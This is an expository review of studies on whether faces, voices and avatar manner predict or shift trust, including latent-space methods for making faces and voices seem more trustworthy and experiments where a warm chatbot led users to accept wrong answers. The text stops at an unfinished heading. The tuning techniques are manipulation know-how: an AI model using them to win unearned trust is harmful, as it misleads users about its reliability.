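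Other systems only predict how people seem. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents a model that infers "apparent" personality, meaning the impression a face gives before any interaction. Modelling this impression is reasonable as long as nobody confuses it with character. Safra, Chevallier, Grèzes and Baumard trained an algorithm to rate the trustworthiness of portraits painted between 1500 and 2000, found that the ratings rose over time, and took this as evidence that people had become more trusting. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (Guest, 2022) argues that problems with the method undermine this conclusion and compares the algorithm to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces.

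Dolan (2026), in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, reports that general-purpose chatbots also use facial features to decide who is trustworthy or likely to commit crimes. If a chatbot agrees with human judges about a face, it may just have learned their mistakes.

### Voices

In *Linking men's voice pitch to actual and perceived trustworthiness across domains*, Schild, Stern and Zettler ran a similar test on the voices of 181 men. The men answered questionnaires about their honesty, played a trust game for real money, and reported whether they had ever been sexually unfaithful in a committed relationship. They then read a passage about rainbows aloud. Ninety-five listeners heard one sentence from each man. Some rated how trustworthy he sounded, others how likely they would be to trust him with money, and others how likely he was to cheat on a partner.

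Listeners' willingness to trust a man with money correlated at −0.03 with the share he returned in the game. With 181 speakers, the margin of error is about 0.15, so a true correlation as high as 0.14 is unlikely. General impressions of trustworthiness did not predict the questionnaire scores either. The men's answers to ten questions about honesty and humility correlated at 0.23 with what they returned, so behaviour in the game was partly predictable.

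The exception was infidelity. Women's ratings of how likely a man was to cheat predicted whether he admitted to having cheated, but men's ratings did not. This matches the finding that people judge unfaithfulness from faces somewhat better than honesty. But only 25 men admitted to cheating, the analysis was exploratory, and the result barely reached significance (p = 0.049). Even a solid result would not help users of an AI system, because the system has no romantic partner.

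Listeners were more willing to entrust money to men with lower-pitched voices, but thought these men were more likely to cheat on a partner. The pitch of a man's voice had no detectable relation to how much money he returned.

### From people to AI systems

Machneva and colleagues studied an intermediate case, cartoon avatars that people made to represent themselves. Raters relied heavily on their impressions of these avatars: the odds that a rater trusted an avatar's creator were about three times as high when the avatar's rating was one standard deviation higher. Yet the avatars' average ratings had a correlation of −0.01 with how much their creators returned. With 360 avatars, the margin of error is about 0.10, so the study is large enough to rule out a correlation of 0.14, unlike the smaller studies on faces.

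The avatars also left out information that could have helped raters predict who would return money. Older creators returned somewhat more, but raters did not trust their avatars more. Raters trusted female avatars more, although women returned about as much as men.

Any accuracy in predicting behaviour from a human face depends on the face and the behaviour belonging to the same person. Guenzel and colleagues list three possible links between face and personality: genes, hormones, and how people see themselves and are seen by others. Slepian and Ames's account is a version of the third. None of these links connects an avatar to a language model. The model did not inherit the face or develop with it, and the company that runs the system can easily replace the face without changing the model's answers.

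Jaeger and colleagues note that people may spot cooperative partners better than chance after a brief meeting, perhaps because human gestures reveal intentions. Seeing an avatar move doesn't restore this link between impressions and behaviour, because animation software generates its gestures and the operator can choose those too.

A weaker version of Slepian and Ames's mechanism could apply to AI avatars. Users might be more patient with a friendly face and explain their problems more fully, and the model might then give better answers. In that case, the face would predict the model's behaviour to some degree, but only because of how users responded to it.

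An avatar's appearance can therefore predict its behaviour only if operators of reliable systems tend to choose different faces from operators of unreliable ones. Suppose half of all operators run reliable systems and half run unreliable ones, and researchers have found the face that people trust most. In this made-up example, the last column is the correlation between using that face and running a reliable system.

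| Situation | Reliable operators using the face | Unreliable operators using it | Chance that a system with the face is reliable | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The face is expensive | 60% | 20% | 75% | 0.41 |
| Anyone can have it | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Unreliable operators try hardest | 50% | 90% | 36% | −0.44 |

In the first row, polish is a sign of quality, but a developer who can afford it hasn't necessarily spent money on accuracy. Polish also stops being a sign of quality once a commercial library sells the same face to everyone. Jaeger and colleagues describe the same objection to treating human faces as signs of honesty, which is that selfish people who happened to have the right features would be trusted without earning it. Such imitation would take generations in humans, who can't easily change their bone structure, whereas an operator can give an avatar the same face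 by copying a file.

The last row would make a trustworthy-looking avatar a warning sign. An operator with a good system can attract users with its answers, whereas one with a bad system needs a trustworthy face more. But the opposite could also be true, because users who try a good system tend to stay. Each new user is then worth more to its operator, which may spend more on attracting them. Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly users notice errors. If they notice quickly, the face gets the operator of a bad system little more than a first visit. In fields such as medical or legal advice, where users may not discover a wrong answer for months, that operator could profit from the face for much longer.

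An avatar can also be informative as a label. If an operator always uses the same face for the same system, users who have had good answers from that system can recognise it and come back. An ugly cartoon would work just as well, because the information comes from the system's record. The label becomes unreliable if the operator switches to a cheaper model but keeps the same face, which it can do without telling anyone.

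Researchers could find out which row describes the current market by collecting avatars from AI systems, having people rate them, and comparing the ratings with each system's error rate on the same tasks. They would need many systems, because with only 31, the number of faces Jaeger and colleagues used, they could easily miss a correlation of 0.14 in either direction.

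## Can a face or voice be made to seem more trustworthy?

Researchers can make a face or voice seem more trustworthy to the average judge without knowing in advance which features matter. They collect ratings of random faces, work out which changes go with higher ratings, and apply those changes to a new face. Some image generators also produce faces that people rate as more trustworthy than real ones, although the researchers who found this weren't trying to make trustworthy faces.

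### Finding the direction

A researcher who suspects that eyebrows affect how trustworthy a face seems could alter them in some photographs and ask for new ratings, but there are too many features to test this way. Todorov and colleagues point out that 20 features with only two versions each give more than a million combinations, and that researchers would miss any feature they hadn't thought of.

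Their alternative starts from a latent space, which is the set of numerical coordinates from which a generative model produces an image. Every face in the space is a list of numbers, and changing the numbers changes the face. The method has four steps:

1. Generate several hundred faces from random coordinates.
2. Ask people to rate how trustworthy each face looks, and average their ratings.
3. Find the equation that best predicts the average rating from the coordinates.
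4. Use the equation to alter new faces, and check the result with new judges.

The equation is usually a weighted sum:

*predicted rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d*

Here *z₁* to *z_d* are the face's coordinates, and *w₁* to *w_d* are the weights that the researchers estimate from the ratings. Together, those weights form a direction in the latent space, called *w*. To alter a face, the researchers move it along that direction:

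*z′ = z + αw*

A positive α makes the face look more trustworthy, and a negative α makes it look less so.

Suppose a latent space has two coordinates, and the ratings give a starting value of 4 and weights of 0.6 and −0.2. A face at (1, 2) has a predicted rating of 4 + 0.6 − 0.4, or 4.2. With α = 2, the face moves to (2.2, 1.6), and its predicted rating rises to 5.0. This method produces any given increase with the smallest possible change in the coordinates, so the altered face tends to look like the same person.

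The last step tests the prediction, which could still be wrong because an equation can fit quirks of one particular set of faces and judges.

### From laser scans to a million judgments

Oosterhof and Todorov used a latent space built from 3D laser scans, in which 50 numbers described the shape of a face. They generated 300 faces, and 29 people rated them for trustworthiness. They then took a new set of faces, made seven versions of each, evenly spaced along the trustworthiness direction, and showed them to 17 new judges.

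The ratings rose unevenly along the direction. Judges distinguished the untrustworthy-looking versions from one another better than the trustworthy-looking ones. So a designer would probably gain more by replacing a face that looks slightly untrustworthy than by refining one that already looks trustworthy.

Researchers can also combine directions. Oosterhof and Todorov made faces look threatening by mixing equal parts of a dominance direction and the reverse of the trustworthiness direction. When they fitted a separate direction to ratings of threat, it was almost identical to this mix.

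These early faces were obviously computer graphics. *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to photorealistic faces from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to tell them from real photographs. This one had been trained on 70,000 photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr and represented each face with 512 numbers.

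Peterson and colleagues collected 1,020,000 judgments from 4,157 people about 1,004 faces. The judgments covered 34 attributes, including age, hair colour, trustworthiness and whether the person looked smart. At least 30 people judged each face on each attribute.

With 512 weights to estimate from about 1,000 faces, an ordinary regression could easily fit noise rather than a real pattern. Peterson and colleagues used a version that penalises large weights, and tested its predictions on faces they had left out of the fit. For most attributes, the equation explained between half and four-fifths of the variation in average ratings. For every attribute except masculinity, its accuracy was still improving as they added faces. A company with millions of users could collect far more data.

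They then ran 20 experiments with 1,000 new participants. In each experiment, they shifted 50 faces half a standard deviation up or down on one attribute. Half the experiments used synthetic faces and half used photographs of real people, converted into coordinates in the latent space. Ratings changed as intended in every experiment except the one meant to make real faces look more familiar. The trustworthiness direction worked on both kinds of face, so an operator could apply it to a photograph of an employee as easily as to an invented face.

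Peterson and colleagues warn that people may not notice such changes when they are subtle. The researchers are also listed as inventors on a related US patent, so the method has at least some commercial interest. Most of their raters were white Americans, and StyleGAN2 produced too few faces of Black people and other minorities, so their trustworthiness direction may work less well for users elsewhere.

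Altering a face to look more trustworthy may also do little to make an AI system seem competent, because average ratings of how trustworthy and how smart a face looked correlated at only 0.02. The altered face will probably look gentler, since ratings of trustworthiness and dominance correlated at −0.81. The weak link between looking trustworthy and looking smart may not hold for other sets of faces, because earlier studies found correlations as high as about 0.8 between trustworthiness and competence. Peterson and colleagues used a more varied set, which included children.

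### Keeping attractiveness constant

People tend to rate attractive faces as trustworthy, so using those ratings to make a face look more trustworthy also makes it more attractive. Researchers then can't easily tell whether people are responding to apparent trustworthiness or just to good looks.

The solution is to remove the part of the trustworthiness direction that overlaps with attractiveness. If *a* is a direction fitted to attractiveness ratings, the corrected direction is:

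*w − a × (w · a) / (a · a)*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the products. In the two-coordinate example, if the attractiveness weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the corrected trustworthiness weights are 0.4 and −0.4. Moving the face from (1, 2) with α = 2 then takes it to (1.8, 1.2). Its predicted trustworthiness rises from 4.2 to 4.84, a slightly smaller rise than before, and its predicted attractiveness stays the same.

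In *Trustworthiness judgments without the halo effect*, Wedel and colleagues (2023) tried to separate perceived trustworthiness from attractiveness in computer-generated faces. The directions they used to change the two traits correlated at 0.53. If the attractiveness component is removed from the trustworthiness direction, a step of the same length should therefore keep about 85% of the predicted gain in trustworthiness (√(1 − 0.53²)).

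Researchers altered 25 faces in steps of one standard deviation and asked people to rate them on seven-point scales. With the standard direction, each step raised trustworthiness ratings by 0.27 points and attractiveness ratings by 0.11. With the corrected direction, each step raised trustworthiness by 0.33 points and lowered attractiveness by 0.02. Different people rated the two sets, so the larger increase in trustworthiness doesn't mean the correction made the method stronger. But the corrected results do show that people can find a face more trustworthy without finding it more attractive.

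With attractiveness removed, the remaining changes mostly resembled a smile. Judges rated the altered faces as happier and more approachable. Software that estimates facial muscle activity also detected more raised cheeks and lip corners, although the faces were supposed to be at rest.

### One person's idea of a trustworthy face

A direction fitted to average ratings captures only the taste that judges share, and shared taste accounts for less than half of the meaningful variance in trustworthiness ratings. The same change can raise one person's rating and lower another's. Suppose the weights of 0.6 and −0.2 were fitted to Ana's ratings, and Cara's ratings give weights of −0.5 and 0.1. The change that raises Ana's predicted rating by 0.8 points then lowers Cara's by 0.64.

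*A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) introduces a way to model a single person's judgments of faces. Earlier methods produced either blurry, noisy pictures or faces that were obviously computer-generated. The new method samples faces from a photorealistic latent space and uses reverse correlation, an older technique from vision research. Experimenters vary the images at random, record one person's responses, and work backwards to the features that predict those responses.

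The resulting pictures are persuasive but weak evidence, because a good image generator turns almost any coordinates into a convincing face, even coordinates from careless answers. Predicting what the same person will think of new faces is a stronger test of the model. According to Todorov and colleagues, models of trustworthiness built from a participant's own judgments predicted that participant's later judgments better than models built from other people's. For masculinity, on which people mostly agree, the two kinds of model predicted equally well. *Individualized models of social judgments and context-dependent representations* (2025), by the same three researchers, also reports that the method gives reliable results.

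A company would need data from each user to do this, though not necessarily ratings. Todorov and colleagues note that researchers can fit a direction to any response they can measure reliably, such as reaction times or pupil size. A company might use which of several avatars a user picks, or how long the user talks to each. These measures would be noisier than direct ratings, since people also leave a conversation when they have their answer.

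### Morphing voices

Researchers can find a direction for voices by separately averaging the recordings that people rate most and least trustworthy. Belin and colleagues did this with recordings of 32 men saying "hello", using the eight highest-rated voices and the eight lowest-rated. An average of the raw recordings would sound like a crowd, so they used software that separates each recording into components such as pitch and timing, and they marked matching points by hand to line the recordings up.

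They then produced nine new versions of the word by morphing between the two averages:

*new voice = low average + t × (high average − low average)*

The result is the untrustworthy-sounding average at t = 0 and the trustworthy-sounding average at t = 1. Belin and colleagues also used t = −0.5 and t = 1.5 to produce caricatures, which exaggerate the differences between the two averages.

Five hundred listeners rated the nine versions, and Belin and colleagues expressed each rating in standard deviations from that listener's mean. The average rating was −0.67 for the untrustworthy caricature, −0.39 for the untrustworthy average, 0.40 for the trustworthy average and 0.80 for the trustworthy caricature. A voice designer may therefore be able to make a voice sound more trustworthy than the blend of trustworthy-sounding voices that the method starts from. A version's position on the scale correlated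 at 0.99 with its average rating. The ratings barely changed when the researchers morphed between averages of randomly grouped women's voices.

The 0.99 figure describes averages, not individual listeners, and the experiment used only one word and one pair of averaged male voices. Belin and colleagues did not add the difference between those two voices to a new speaker's voice, whereas Peterson and colleagues showed that their direction could alter new faces. Several acoustic features also changed together, so the distinctive pitch contour may not be the only cause.

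A voice can also seem more trustworthy because it resembles the listener's own. *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025) cites studies in which people preferred artificial agents with their own accent or ethnicity and often found them more personable and credible. A system that has heard a user speak could imitate their accent or morph its voice partway towards theirs.

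But their own experiment found no sign of this preference. White, Black and South Asian listeners in the UK all tended to rate White speakers as the most trustworthy. Another study they cite found that Singaporean Chinese listeners trusted speakers from mainland China more, possibly because the listeners associated those speakers with strong norms about returning favours. Similarity may matter less than what listeners associate with an accent.

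### Synthetic faces that nobody tuned

In the studies described so far, researchers were trying to change how trustworthy a face or voice seemed. *Synthetic Faces Are More Trustworthy Than Real Faces* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022) found that people rated faces generated by StyleGAN2 as more trustworthy than real ones, though the faces had not been generated with that aim. The study used a neural network to match each of 400 generated faces with a similar-looking real photograph. Then 223 people each rated the trustworthiness of 128 of the 800 faces on a seven-point scale.

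The synthetic faces averaged 4.82 for trustworthiness and the real ones 4.48, a difference of 0.34 points, or about half a standard deviation. Nightingale and Farid describe this as 7.7% more trustworthy, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. For comparison, women's faces scored 0.58 points higher than men's in the same study.

Nightingale and Farid wondered whether impressions of trustworthiness might help people spot fakes. In an earlier experiment with the same faces, participants classified them correctly as real or synthetic only 48% of the time, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*.

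McGuire and colleagues later added faces from a diffusion model, a newer type of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* reports that people found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces but more trustworthy. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* gives average trustworthiness ratings of 4.03 for real faces, 4.36 for GAN faces and 4.70 for diffusion faces.

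McGuire and colleagues found a gap of 0.33 points between GAN and real faces, almost exactly what Nightingale and Farid had found. They used the same sets of real and GAN faces, so the confirmation is not fully independent. Their result shows that new raters react to those faces in the same way, but other faces from the same generator might give a different gap.

### Are synthetic faces trusted because they are average?

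Nightingale and Farid suggest that synthetic faces seem trustworthy because they look more like an average face. Psychologists often describe faces as points in a mental space, with a typical face at the centre. Faces near the centre seem more familiar, and people tend to trust what seems familiar.

Image generators tend to produce such faces for a technical reason. Coordinates far from the middle of a GAN's latent space tend to give distorted images, so users often apply the "truncation trick", which pulls the coordinates towards the middle. Peterson and colleagues did this, then removed any faces that still looked wrong. Both steps improve the pictures but reduce their variety.

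Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested the explanation on 1,200 faces, 400 from each of McGuire and colleagues' three sources. They used software to locate 478 points on each face, then lined up the faces and measured how far each was from the average real face of the same gender and race. The table combines their measurements with the trust ratings that Lancaster University reports.

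| Faces | Average trust rating | Average distance from the typical face | Generator's training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 4.03 | 0.053 | none |
| GAN (StyleGAN2) | 4.36 | 0.046 | Flickr photographs |
| Diffusion (Adobe Firefly) | 4.70 | 0.047 | stock and openly licensed images |

Both kinds of synthetic face were closer to the typical face than real faces were, so the first part of the explanation holds. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes another study that found AI faces to be unusually average. But averageness doesn't easily explain why people trusted diffusion faces more than GAN faces, because the two were about equally average.

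Ivory and Nightingale also checked whether more average faces were rated more trustworthy within each of 24 groups, defined by source, gender and race. The trend was statistically significant in 11 groups and positive in all of them except real East Asian men, among whom more average faces were rated less trustworthy. With 24 tests, about one significant result would appear by chance even if averageness had no effect, so that exception may be noise, but ten positive results are too many to dismiss in the same way.

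The effect of averageness is still too small to explain the whole gap. Across the 24 groups, trust ratings rose by about 0.18 points on average for each standard deviation of averageness. GAN faces were about half a standard deviation more average than real ones, so averageness would account for roughly 0.09 points of their 0.33-point gap, and for about 0.08 points of the 0.67-point gap for diffusion faces. These are rough estimates because the effect varied widely between groups. Among GAN faces, it was strongest for white women, at 0.66 points per standard deviation, and almost absent for East Asian women.

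Another limitation is that the 478 points describe the shape of a face but not its skin, hair or lighting. Todorov and colleagues say that brightness and colour matter as much as shape for these judgments. Averaging also evens out skin, so a fuller measure might explain more. But the measure may partly reflect smiling. Nearly two-thirds of the real faces were smiling, so a smiling face is probably closer to their average than a solemn one.

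More frequent smiling does not explain why people trusted GAN faces more than real ones. According to the earlier Lancaster University article, 58.8% of the GAN faces smiled, compared with 65.5% of the real faces. These percentages do not measure how broad or convincing the smiles were.

The training images are a more promising explanation for the diffusion faces. Adobe trained Firefly partly on its stock library. Stock photographers often use models, flattering light and friendly expressions, because companies buy pictures that make a good impression. Firefly's faces may seem trustworthy because it copied that style. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate real stock portraits alongside Firefly's faces. If the real portraits also scored about 4.70, the generator itself would have added little.

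This explanation works less well for the GAN, because the real faces in the comparison came from the same Flickr collection used to train it. Screening after generation may matter more there. Researchers removed synthetic faces with obvious flaws, and people may also find such faces harder to trust.

Realism also does not seem to explain why people trust these faces. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, found that people judged white AI faces to be human more often than actual human faces, which they link to training on disproportionately white faces. But the diffusion faces looked less real than the GAN faces and still earned more trust. Research on older generators found that people trusted synthetic faces less than real ones, so the advantage depends on the generator and may change again.

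### Synthetic voices

Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues compared six human speakers with six commercial text-to-speech voices. Each set had one male and one female voice for each of three ethnic groups (white, Black and South Asian), which the synthetic voices represented by accent. The voices spoke three ordinary sentences, such as "Hi, the shops are still open." The human speakers recorded the sentences first in their natural tone and then while trying to sound trustworthy. Then 180 listeners rated the clips on a seven-point scale.

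The synthetic voices scored about 0.9 points higher than the humans' natural voices. The gap was 1.27 points for Black speakers and 1.01 for South Asian speakers, but only about 0.5 for white speakers. Scores did not differ significantly between synthetic voices of different ethnicities. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the human speakers chosen for comparison, and two speakers per ethnic group are too few to represent their groups.

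When the human speakers tried to sound trustworthy, the synthetic voices lost their advantage. According to the paper's abstract, synthetic voices then scored lower than human ones, but the overall difference was tiny and not statistically significant (p = 0.35). Only the white human speakers scored higher than the synthetic voices. Black synthetic voices scored slightly higher than the South Asian human speakers.

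The speakers' ratings rose by about one point when they tried to sound trustworthy, even though the researchers gave them no examples to imitate. The speakers had not become any more reliable between the two recordings. The synthetic voices used their default settings, so a developer who adjusted one might also raise its ratings.

Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues recommend moderately fast speech, a higher pitch and fewer vocal irregularities. Their results support the first two more clearly than the third. Listeners gave lower ratings to voices with more unsteady pitch and loudness, but also to voices with less noise in the signal. The analysis estimated the effects of ten acoustic features from only 12 speakers, who differed in many features at once. A developer would learn more by changing one feature at a time in a single voice.

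## Do an avatar's looks, voice and manner change whether people follow it?

Changing an avatar's looks, voice or manner often changes how people rate it, but less reliably changes what they do. Some studies also ask about intentions, such as whether someone would use an app again. Intentions are closer to behaviour than ratings are, but stating one has no consequences for the person. The most useful studies record choices with consequences, where someone who trusts the wrong adviser loses money or gets an answer wrong.

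### Ratings and the uncanny valley

Designers of realistic avatars have long worried about the uncanny valley. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like artificial figures more as they look more human, until the figures look almost human and small flaws make them unsettling. A cartoon would avoid this effect, and so would a perfect copy of a person. If Mori was right, a realistic avatar whose lips move slightly wrongly should seem less trustworthy than a cartoon.

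In early 2024, 491 people in Germany watched a one-minute video of an AI-generated avatar explaining how gene therapy might treat colour blindness. The script was always the same, but the avatar was either realistic or stylised, and either male or female. Participants rated the realistic avatars higher for expertise, integrity and benevolence, although the researchers had expected the stylised ones to win more trust. These effects were small, with realism accounting for about 1% of the variation in expertise ratings and 4% in benevolence ratings. The male avatars also scored higher for expertise than the female ones.

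This result doesn't refute the uncanny valley, because the realistic avatars may not have been realistic enough to reach it. They averaged 2.90 on a five-point scale of realism, and the stylised ones 2.07. The study also used only one video of each type, so one badly animated stylised avatar could account for much of the difference.

A better-looking picture doesn't necessarily make the person in it seem more trustworthy. Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, compared professional photographs of 12 people with headshots of the same people made with an AI photo app. They showed three pictures each to 817 American adults. Participants rated the generated headshots about 0.2 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. They rated the people in those headshots only 0.12 points higher for trustworthiness on a nine-point scale, a difference that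 was not statistically significant. The margin of error was about 0.22 points, so the true effect is probably no larger than a fifth of a standard deviation.

Nightingale and Farid found a larger advantage for synthetic faces, but their generator could invent faces, whereas the photo app had to preserve a particular person's face. The advantage may therefore come mostly from which face the generator produces rather than how it renders that face. A company that creates an avatar from scratch can also invent its face.

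Long and colleagues also told some participants, not always truthfully, that AI had generated the picture. This lowered the picture's quality rating by 0.15 points but had no detectable average effect on how trustworthy the person seemed.

An AI system's manner can affect ratings much more than these changes in appearance did. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people complete 18 exchanges each with a chatbot. For about half of them, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was. Trust ratings rose by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale from the least to the most competent version, but by only 0.6 from the coldest to the warmest. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed.

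Almost all of warmth's effect on trust came from the difference between the coldest version and the middle one. A company might therefore gain some trust by making a cold assistant friendly, but little more by making a friendly one effusive.

The gap between 2.3 and 0.6 partly depends on how incompetent the researchers made the worst version, since hardly anyone would trust a chatbot that gave useless answers. Each participant also used every combination of warmth and competence, which made the differences easy to notice. Still, users responded mostly to competence, which they could see in the answers and which, unlike a warm tone, was relevant to whether an answer was right.

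### What people say they would do

Emotional expressions can put people off an avatar, though companies often add them to make avatars more engaging. *When Digital Human Avatars Emote, Users Pull Back* (Stamos, Lamprinakos and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on avatars in health and tourism apps. When the avatars expressed emotions, participants trusted them less and were less inclined to use the apps. The drop in trust statistically accounted for the drop in intended use, but only among people who don't readily see human qualities in objects.

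That analysis can't show that distrust caused the reluctance, because someone who found an avatar irritating might have rated it poorly on both questions. "Expressing emotions" covers everything from a smile to a look of disgust, so the result isn't a reason to remove a faint smile from an avatar's resting face.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader change of manner in six countries. Its 2,400 participants each chatted for about four minutes with one of four versions of GPT-4o, and all were told it was an AI. The plainest version had a robot emoji, replied promptly and kept to the facts. The most humanlike version had a human emoji and a name (Alex, in English), varied the speed of its replies, used informal language and asked friendly follow-up questions.

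Participants rated this version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but they didn't report significantly more trust in it. Yet in an earlier survey by the same researchers, 76% of 1,100 people wanted a more humanlike chatbot than the one they had just used.

The average may hide differences between countries. Humanlike design made Brazilians more inclined to use AI again and raised the trust they reported. Japanese participants were less inclined to use AI again and reported less trust when the version had the name and informal style but not the extra warmth. However, each version had only about 100 users per country. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of these would look significant by chance.

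### Sending money

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also had participants play a trust game in which they could send the chatbot up to 100 points. People sent almost the same amount to the plainest and most humanlike versions, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. Each version had about 600 users, so the margin of error is about 0.11 standard deviations, and any true effect on the average participant is small. People did send more messages to the most humanlike version, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

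The researchers suggest that participants didn't entrust more money to the humanlike version because it seemed no more competent or intelligent than the plain one. That fits what Kadambi and colleagues found about competence and trust. But a trust game is an odd test of a chatbot, which has no use for money. Some participants may have been guessing how the researchers had programmed it to play.

A voice can greatly change how trustworthy people rate a speaker while having little effect on how much they invest. In *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours*, Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2021) recorded a man saying short phrases such as "Hello, it's me" in a cheerful voice and in a neutral one. Listeners who heard only the cheerful voice rated its trustworthiness 5.29 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who heard only the neutral voice rated it 4.17. This is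 a large difference, about one standard deviation.

Eighty other people then played 20 rounds of an investment game with a partner who had one of these voices, investing between 1 and 10 tokens in each round. The partner was really a program that either always returned more than the participant had invested (generous) or usually returned less (mean).

| Partner | Average investment, cheerful voice | Average investment, neutral voice |
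|---|---|---|
| Generous | 7.68 | 7.61 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.46 |

The partner's behaviour changed investments by more than three tokens, and the voice changed them by less than half a token. This is the result we would hope for, because investors could learn far more about their partner from the returns than from a cheerful "hello".

The first round is a better test of the voice alone, because the investors had not yet seen any returns. They invested 6.15 tokens on average with the cheerful partner and 5.70 with the neutral one. With 40 people per voice, the margin of error on that difference is almost one token, so the cheerful voice may have had no effect on first investments, or it may have added more than a token.

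Knight and colleagues note that earlier experiments did find that voice affected investments. The voices in those experiments sometimes had regional accents and said things relevant to the game, such as promising to return more money. Knight and colleagues removed both features to isolate the sound of the voice, and doing so may also have removed the voice's effect on investments.

*Vox Unpopuli*, which describes three experiments on male voices, also suggests that a speaker's words matter more than the pitch of the voice. Changing the pitch had no significant effect on trust games, whether the money was real or hypothetical. The third experiment varied both the pitch and how charismatic the speech was. Pitch again made no significant difference to behaviour in a coordination game, donation decisions or how good a leader the speaker seemed, but the charismatic content influenced both behaviour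 and impressions.

Schild, Stern and Zettler's listeners said they would be more willing to trust lower-voiced men with money, but people may say this without acting on it. Pitch is also only one part of how a voice sounds, and changing it alone would not reproduce the contour of Belin and colleagues' trustworthy "hello".

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that people may have given more to AI fundraisers they trusted less. Each of 360 people chatted for three minutes with one of eight versions of an AI fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give. Half of the versions were optimistic, and half were pessimistic and talked about loss and death. People trusted the pessimistic versions less and considered them less competent, yet tended to give them more.

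The difference in donations was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and accounted for about 1% of the variation. Donations did not differ significantly across the eight versions as a whole. This is weak evidence that distrust and generosity can go together, but it is a good illustration of why correlations between trust and behaviour can mislead.

Among the participants, those who trusted the fundraiser more gave more. In one statistical model, each extra point of trust went with another €0.97, and each extra point of perceived competence with another €0.92. The pessimistic versions scored 0.22 points lower on trust and 0.37 points lower on competence. If the ratings had caused the donations, these versions should have raised about €0.55 less per person:

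*0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92 ≈ €0.55*

They raised slightly more. Perhaps people who already cared about wildlife gave both higher ratings and more money. If so, a charity that made its fundraiser seem more trustworthy would not necessarily raise more money.

### Following instructions and answers

An AI adviser rarely asks for money. What matters more is whether people do what it tells them, including when it is wrong.

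In an experiment by de Souza Cardoso and colleagues, 21 people wearing mixed-reality headsets had three minutes to switch off a flashing, beeping device. Two avatars stood in front of them and gave instructions that sometimes conflicted. Both avatars portrayed the same actor, but one was a computer-modelled character and the other came from three-dimensional video of him. Participants gave the two similar trust ratings and did not consistently follow either. When the avatars disagreed, participants followed the first of the two instructions 65% of the time.

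With so few participants, though, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences in ratings, of about 0.64 standard deviations or more. The researchers had also matched the avatars' identity and expressions, so neither had an obvious advantage in seeming trustworthy.

A warm manner, however, did make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared with each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. The warm chatbot gave the same facts as the neutral one, but used emojis and emotional language and opened each answer with "Amazing question!" Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

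Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the person. Some checked everything, and others trusted the chatbot by default. The chatbot's warmth seems to have affected whether people agreed with it more than whether they checked its answers. People who used the warm version agreed with its wrong answers more often.

This is the most direct evidence here that an uninformative cue can lead people to rely on a bad answer, although the cue was in the wording and not in a face or voice. Participants also rated the warm chatbot only modestly warmer than the neutral one (5.66 against 4.78 out of 7), so comparison with a colder chatbot might have shown a larger effect.

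Adding a face and a voice to a chatbot can change choices too. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 576 Americans do a simulated shopping task twice. The task offered four pairs of products at matched prices, and one product in each pair had less packaging. In between, some participants talked aloud with an animated avatar about sustainability, others typed to a text chatbot about it, and a control group had no conversation. The avatar was a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman.

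After the conversation, people who had talked to an avatar chose between 0.40 and 0.61 more low-packaging products, out of four, than the control group. The text chatbot had practically no effect. The fairest comparison is between the text chatbot and the avatar of an unnamed woman, because both had the same facts and an equally ordinary persona. People who talked to the woman chose 0.40 more low-packaging products than those who used the chatbot.

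Each avatar combined a face, a voice and spoken conversation, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Perceived credibility doesn't seem to explain the result. The Thunberg avatar had the largest advantage over the text chatbot, but its credibility ratings accounted for almost none of it. Speaking aloud may simply hold people's attention better than typing.

The choices were also easy, because the greener product cost no more and nobody received anything they picked. When the researchers asked participants to pledge part of their study bonus to a climate cause, the avatars made no detectable difference.

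About half of the participants came back two months later. Those who had talked to the whale still chose about 0.66 more low-packaging products, out of four, than the control group. Some of them had talked to it again in the meantime, so this isn't clean evidence of a lasting effect.

### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

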